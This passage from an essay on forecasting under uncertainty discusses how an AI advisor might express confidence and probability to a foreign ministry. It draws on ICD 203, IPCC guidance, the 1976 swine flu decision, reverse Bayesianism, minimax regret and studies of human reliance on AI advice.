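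The directive also forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A reader who sees "a fall is very unlikely, with low confidence" might conclude that a fall is fairly likely. Such sentences have confused senior officials, according to the National Intelligence University.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) separates the two differently. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) bases confidence on the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and on how well it agrees (low, medium or high). Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and readers should not interpret it as a probability. In the previous assessment, according to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*, quantitative confidence referred to the correctness of the underlying data, models or analyses.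 The ministry wants to know whether the old record still applies, and the older meaning of confidence is closer to that question.

Both systems also translate probabilities into words, but not into the same ones:

| Probability | ICD 203 | IPCC guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | almost no chance | very unlikely |
| 13% | very unlikely | unlikely |
| 30% | unlikely | unlikely |
| 60% | likely | about as likely as not |

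An advisor should therefore give the number too. In ICD 203, "very unlikely" covers 5 to 20 percent, so an official who saw only those words couldn't tell whether the chance was above the plan's 10 percent threshold.

The two systems disagree most when the evidence is poor. Mastrandrea and colleagues want authors to give a probability only when confidence in it is high or very high. When nobody understands the process well, authors should describe the evidence and explain what the outcome depends on. They should not write "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. ICD 203, by contrast, tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just because they might be wrong.

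The American rule probably suits the ministry better, because the ministry has to decide about the plan this year and an official who gets no number will have to make one up. The IPCC's rule prevents a precise figure from hiding the lack of any basis for it, but a plain statement of low confidence can do that too. The IPCC rule's use of agreement also needs care with AI advisors, since language models tend to make the same mistakes.

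A written standard may not change what people write. A former practitioner complains in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they wrote and edited used the ICD 203 framework. This is the more serious of the writer's two complaints, though a ministry could have software reject any AI forecast that lacked the required parts. The other complaint, that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points, is a little unfair, since most bands on the framework's probability scale are 10 to 25 points wide.

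### The swine flu decision of 1976

An American decision about influenza in early 1976 went wrong largely because nobody stated these things. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructed the decision for the US health secretary.

That January, army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill, and one died after going on an overnight hike while sick. The Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified a swine flu virus related to the one that experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about 20 million people worldwide. By March, investigators had found 13 sick soldiers and signs that up to 500 recruits had been infected, but no spread between people anywhere else in the world.

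Experts had a second precedent in mind. Pandemics had come in 1957 and 1968, each after a large change in the virus, and one leading specialist counted eleven-year intervals back to 1946. Public health officials already expected the next one around 1978 or 1979. This apparent cycle made the Fort Dix cases look like the start of the expected pandemic, although two intervals are very weak evidence of a cycle.

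When the CDC's advisers met on March 10, most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent, but none of them stated a figure. Three days later, the CDC's director, David Sencer, finished a memo that described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and cited the deaths of 1918. Two days after that, with no new evidence, the health secretary told the budget director without qualification that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

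The officials had also merged two questions: whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. If these outcomes were independent and each had a 2 percent chance, the chance of both was 1 in 2,500. If each had a 20 percent chance, it was 1 in 25.

President Ford announced a programme to vaccinate everyone in the country. It began in October and reached more than 40 million people, but the pandemic never came. Officials suspended the programme in December because of signs that the vaccine was linked to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often causes paralysis and can kill.

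Preparing for a pandemic was not obviously foolish. If a repeat of the 1918 pandemic would have killed 500,000 Americans, the expected toll was 20,000 deaths at odds of 1 in 25, but only 200 at odds of 1 in 2,500. The larger mistake was deciding in March both to produce the vaccine and to inject it. Manufacturers had to order eggs for the vaccine within weeks, but the decision about injecting it could have waited.

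One adviser, Russell Alexander, raised this at the meeting when he asked at what point the government should stop preparing to vaccinate everybody and stockpile the vaccine instead, given the progress of the disease and of the preparations, but nobody answered. In *Reflections*, the book's closing chapter, Neustadt and Fineberg broaden his question to ask what evidence, about which things, would change the present course, and what the new course would be. They suggest that Sencer could have tied mass vaccination to a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

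Sencer's staff rejected a stockpile because vaccination takes two weeks to produce immunity, and they feared that air travel would spread the virus faster than that. Some sceptical state officials later claimed they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak, which would have been slow against such a virus. Waiting for a trigger would therefore have been risky. But agreeing on one in March would have forced the officials to compare that risk with the risks of vaccinating, and by summer the continued absence of swine flu would have been some reason not to vaccinate.

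### Likenesses and differences

Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May later developed a method for such cases in *Thinking in Time* (1986). *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes how it works. Decision makers first list what they know, what is unclear and what they are presuming. When someone mentions a past case, the group lists how it resembles and differs from the present one. May advised groups to keep discussing a comparison until they had found at least three similarities and three differences.

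Applied to 1918 and Fort Dix, the lists might have looked like this:

| Likenesses | Differences |
|---|---|
| The viruses were related. | Investigators had found no spread outside one camp. |
| The virus passed from person to person. | Antibiotics could now treat the pneumonia that had killed many people in 1918. |
| Most people under 50 probably had no immunity. | A virus of this type had been mild when people last caught it, in the 1920s. |

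This comparison passes May's test, so counting the likenesses and differences would not have shown whether the precedent applied. The first difference deserved the most weight, because a virus that doesn't spread can't cause a pandemic. A language model can list three likenesses and three differences between almost any two events within seconds. The ministry should therefore ask its advisor which difference would change the outcome, and how.

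According to *The use of history for business decision makers* (2011), Neustadt and May thought that some past case is always useful, even in a new situation, if people understand both its likenesses and its differences. Their main success story is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers dropped comparisons with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade as uninstructive, but a comparison with Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor helped persuade Kennedy not to order a sudden air strike.

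That is weak evidence for the method, since Neustadt and May knew how the crisis had ended, and Kennedy's team was not following their method, which had not yet been written down. Green and Armstrong's experiment with rated analogies is the closest thing to a test, and it supports comparing several cases carefully more than it supports these particular lists.

### Outcomes that nobody has listed

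Reuel Stallones, another of the CDC's advisers, later described the swine flu choice as a table with four cells, which combined having a vaccination programme or not with having a pandemic or not. Public health suffered avoidable harm only in the cell with a pandemic and no programme, so the programme looked like the safe choice. The table left out Guillain-Barré syndrome because nobody had yet recognized its link to flu vaccines.

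An advisor can leave room for such omissions by starting with the broadest question and then dividing the answer among specific causes. If the neighbour's government has a 13 percent chance of falling by any route, the advisor might assign 8 percentage points to a coup, 2 to an uprising, 2 to a lost election and 1 to anything else, which philosophers call a catch-all.

Its size is partly guesswork, though Good's count of one-off crises gives a rough starting point. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, suggest expecting more surprises when one's action has no precedent, when the situation is very complex, and when similar situations have brought surprises before.

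A catch-all can change a decision even if nobody can describe what is in it. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policymaker might prefer the plan in every case anyone has listed and still reject it because of what the list could be missing. The ministry could calculate how bad the missing outcomes would have to be to change its decision. Suppose an investment in the neighbour would gain €20 million on average across the listed outcomes, and the ministry assigns a 4 percent probability to the unlisted ones. The investment is worthwhile unless the unlisted outcomes would cost more than €480 million on average.

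What should happen to the old probabilities when someone thinks of a new outcome? Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose keeping the ratios between them. If the new outcome gets probability δ, each old one becomes

new probability = (1 − δ) × old probability

Suppose an analyst had no catch-all and thought that a fall, if it came, had a 60 percent chance of coming through a coup, 20 percent through an uprising and 20 percent through a lost election. The analyst then realizes that parliament could vote to merge the country with its neighbour, and gives that a 10 percent chance. The old figures become 54, 18 and 18 percent, so a coup is still three times as likely as a lost election.

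The rule doesn't determine the 10 percent. In *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) show what further assumptions would determine the other probabilities, but someone still has to supply the chance of the newly discovered event. They also mention an experiment whose results were consistent with people following the rule.

Steele and Stefánsson reject keeping the old ratios as a general rule, because a new possibility can reasonably change them. For example, a ruling party might choose to merge the country mainly when it expected to lose an election, so the merger's 10 points should perhaps all come from the lost election. The figures would then be 60, 20, 10 and 10, and a coup would be six times as likely as a lost election. Their objection seems right, so an advisor can't update its list by formula alone. Keeping the ratios is still a reasonable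 default when nothing connects the new outcome to any particular old one.

*Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos, 2024) separates the change into two stages, revising the list and then assigning the probabilities. This helps in practice because the new item may simply divide an old one. If the analyst realizes that either the army or the presidential guard could stage a coup, she may need to divide the 60 percent for a coup between them, but she doesn't need to change the other figures.

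The hardest part is noticing that the advisor's list of explanations is incomplete. *New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015) describes a food inspector who tests five restaurant dishes for salmonella. She assumes each dish has a 1 percent chance of infection in a careful kitchen and 20 percent in a careless one. All five tests are positive. The odds now favour a careless kitchen by more than three million to one, but even a careless kitchen would produce five positives only about once in 3,000 visits. She then thinks of a third explanation, that her test strips are contaminated.

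If she had given that explanation a 1 percent chance beforehand and divided the rest equally between the two kinds of kitchen, the five positives would have raised its probability to about 98 percent. An advisor that only compared the listed explanations would have been almost certain of the wrong one. An advisor should also check how well its best explanation predicted the evidence, and look for others if it did so very badly.

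Wenmackers and Romeijn keep a catch-all without a definite probability. They take each new explanation out of it and preserve the ratios among the probabilities of the old ones. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that this method loses ordinary Bayesian reasoning's guarantee that beliefs will approach the truth as evidence accumulates, and offers a version that keeps a form of that guarantee. The guarantee matters less to a ministry with one government to watch and a year to decide than thinking of the test strips in time.

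### Advice that needs no single probability

An advisor can also describe several possible futures and look for a choice that does tolerably well in all of them. *Deciding How to Decide*, an article for managers, recommends choosing a decision-making method based on how well people understand what determines success and how well they can predict the range of outcomes. It argues for using scenarios and comparisons with several past cases more often.

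The ministry's gas contract shows how this works. The figures are invented gains and losses in millions of euros:

| Option | Government survives | Government falls | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year contract | +60 | −40 | 40 |
| One-year contract, renewable | +45 | −5 | 15 |
| No contract | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Regret is the difference between an option's result and the best available result in the same scenario. If the government falls, for instance, the ten-year contract loses 40 when the ministry could have lost nothing, so its regret is 40. The one-year contract has the smallest maximum regret, and calculating this doesn't require knowing how probable each scenario is.

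The one-year contract is safer, but at a 13 percent chance of a fall it is worth 38.5 on average, compared with 47 for the ten-year contract. It is worth more only if the chance is above 30 percent, which is the rate among the aged rulers who had lost the army. The ministry should therefore choose the one-year contract only if it suspects that the true chance is higher than even that rate. It might suspect this because the rate is based on just 20 rulers.

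The choice also depends on which scenarios the writer includes. The writer might add one in which gas prices soar and the ten-year contract gains 200 while the one-year contract gains 60. The one-year contract's largest regret would then rise to 140, and the ten-year contract would have the smallest maximum regret, however unlikely the price rise is.

A more common objection is that nobody can score scenarios, as Aikman complained when Bernanke wanted the Bank of England to use them. An advisor that describes three futures without probabilities can nearly always claim afterwards that it foresaw what happened. The best reply is to attach forecasts that people can check, either by giving each scenario a probability or by stating what the advisor expects if some early event happens. The forecast "If army units refuse the order, the chance of a fall is 25 percent" can be given a Brier score in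 the cases where they refuse. An organization can also count how often events fell outside all of its scenarios and compare that with the share it had reserved for surprises. This comparison takes many cases, and the scenarios need definite boundaries, because no event could fall outside a scenario vague enough to include everything.

### How people respond to an uncertain advisor

A warning is useful only if it leads people to rely less on the advisor when the advisor is likely to be wrong. Suppose an advisor is right on 80 of 100 questions and an analyst working alone would be right on 60 percent. An analyst who accepts every answer gets 80 right. One who grows suspicious in general and replaces 30 of the advisor's answers at random with their own gets 74. But if the advisor flags 30 answers that include 15 of its 20 errors, and the analyst replaces only those 30, the total rises to 83.

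Experiments suggest that an advisor can reduce overreliance by expressing uncertainty. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and were more accurate. They seemed to improve because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

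The doubt an advisor expresses has to match its real chance of error. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Mark Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers, and that longer explanations raised their confidence without making the answers more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A long paragraph about the departed troops could therefore make the ministry trust a forecast more, even if the advisor meant it as a warning.

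Knowing when to distrust an advisor is also not enough to improve a decision. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) showed people an AI's confidence in each prediction. This helped people judge when to trust the AI but did not make the decisions they made with it more accurate. An analyst who rejects a doubtful answer still needs a better one, which is a reason for the advisor to include the observation that would settle the doubt.

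Repeated warnings can become less effective, though the evidence comes from studies of weather warnings, not AI. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) had people decide whether to salt a town's roads before possible frost. A high rate of false alarms led to worse decisions, but lowering it slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of frost improved both the decisions and people's willingness to follow the advice.

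Stating a probability likely helps because a 30 percent forecast doesn't look like a false alarm when the event doesn't happen. But none of these experiments tested a warning that precedent may not apply, and they dealt with medical questions and icy roads, which are very different from a foreign ministry's work. At a minimum, an advisor shouldn't attach the same caution to every answer.

### The ministry's advice, written twice

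As a bare base rate, the advice would be one sentence long, and the ministry would probably not buy the evacuation plan:

> The chance that the neighbour's government will fall within twelve months is about 3 percent.

With a warning, it could read as follows:

> The chance that the neighbour's government will fall within twelve months, by any route, is about 13 percent. Confidence in this estimate is low. The estimate rests on 400 country-years of governments in the region. About 2 percent fell when the ruler had the army's support, compared with 6 of the 20 aged rulers who had lost it. It is unclear whether this ruler still has that support. His foreign guards have left and his soldiers' pay is late, but no unit is known to have disobeyed him. The estimate assumes a 40 percent chance that he has lost the army, which is a judgment the embassy may have grounds to change. The estimate should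 rise to 25 percent if units refuse an order to clear the next large protest, and fall to 7 percent if they obey. The evacuation plan is worth buying now, since it justifies its cost when the chance is above 10 percent. The estimate alone does not justify giving up the gas contract, which would require a chance of about 60 percent. A one-year contract would limit the loss if the regional record turns out to be a poor guide.
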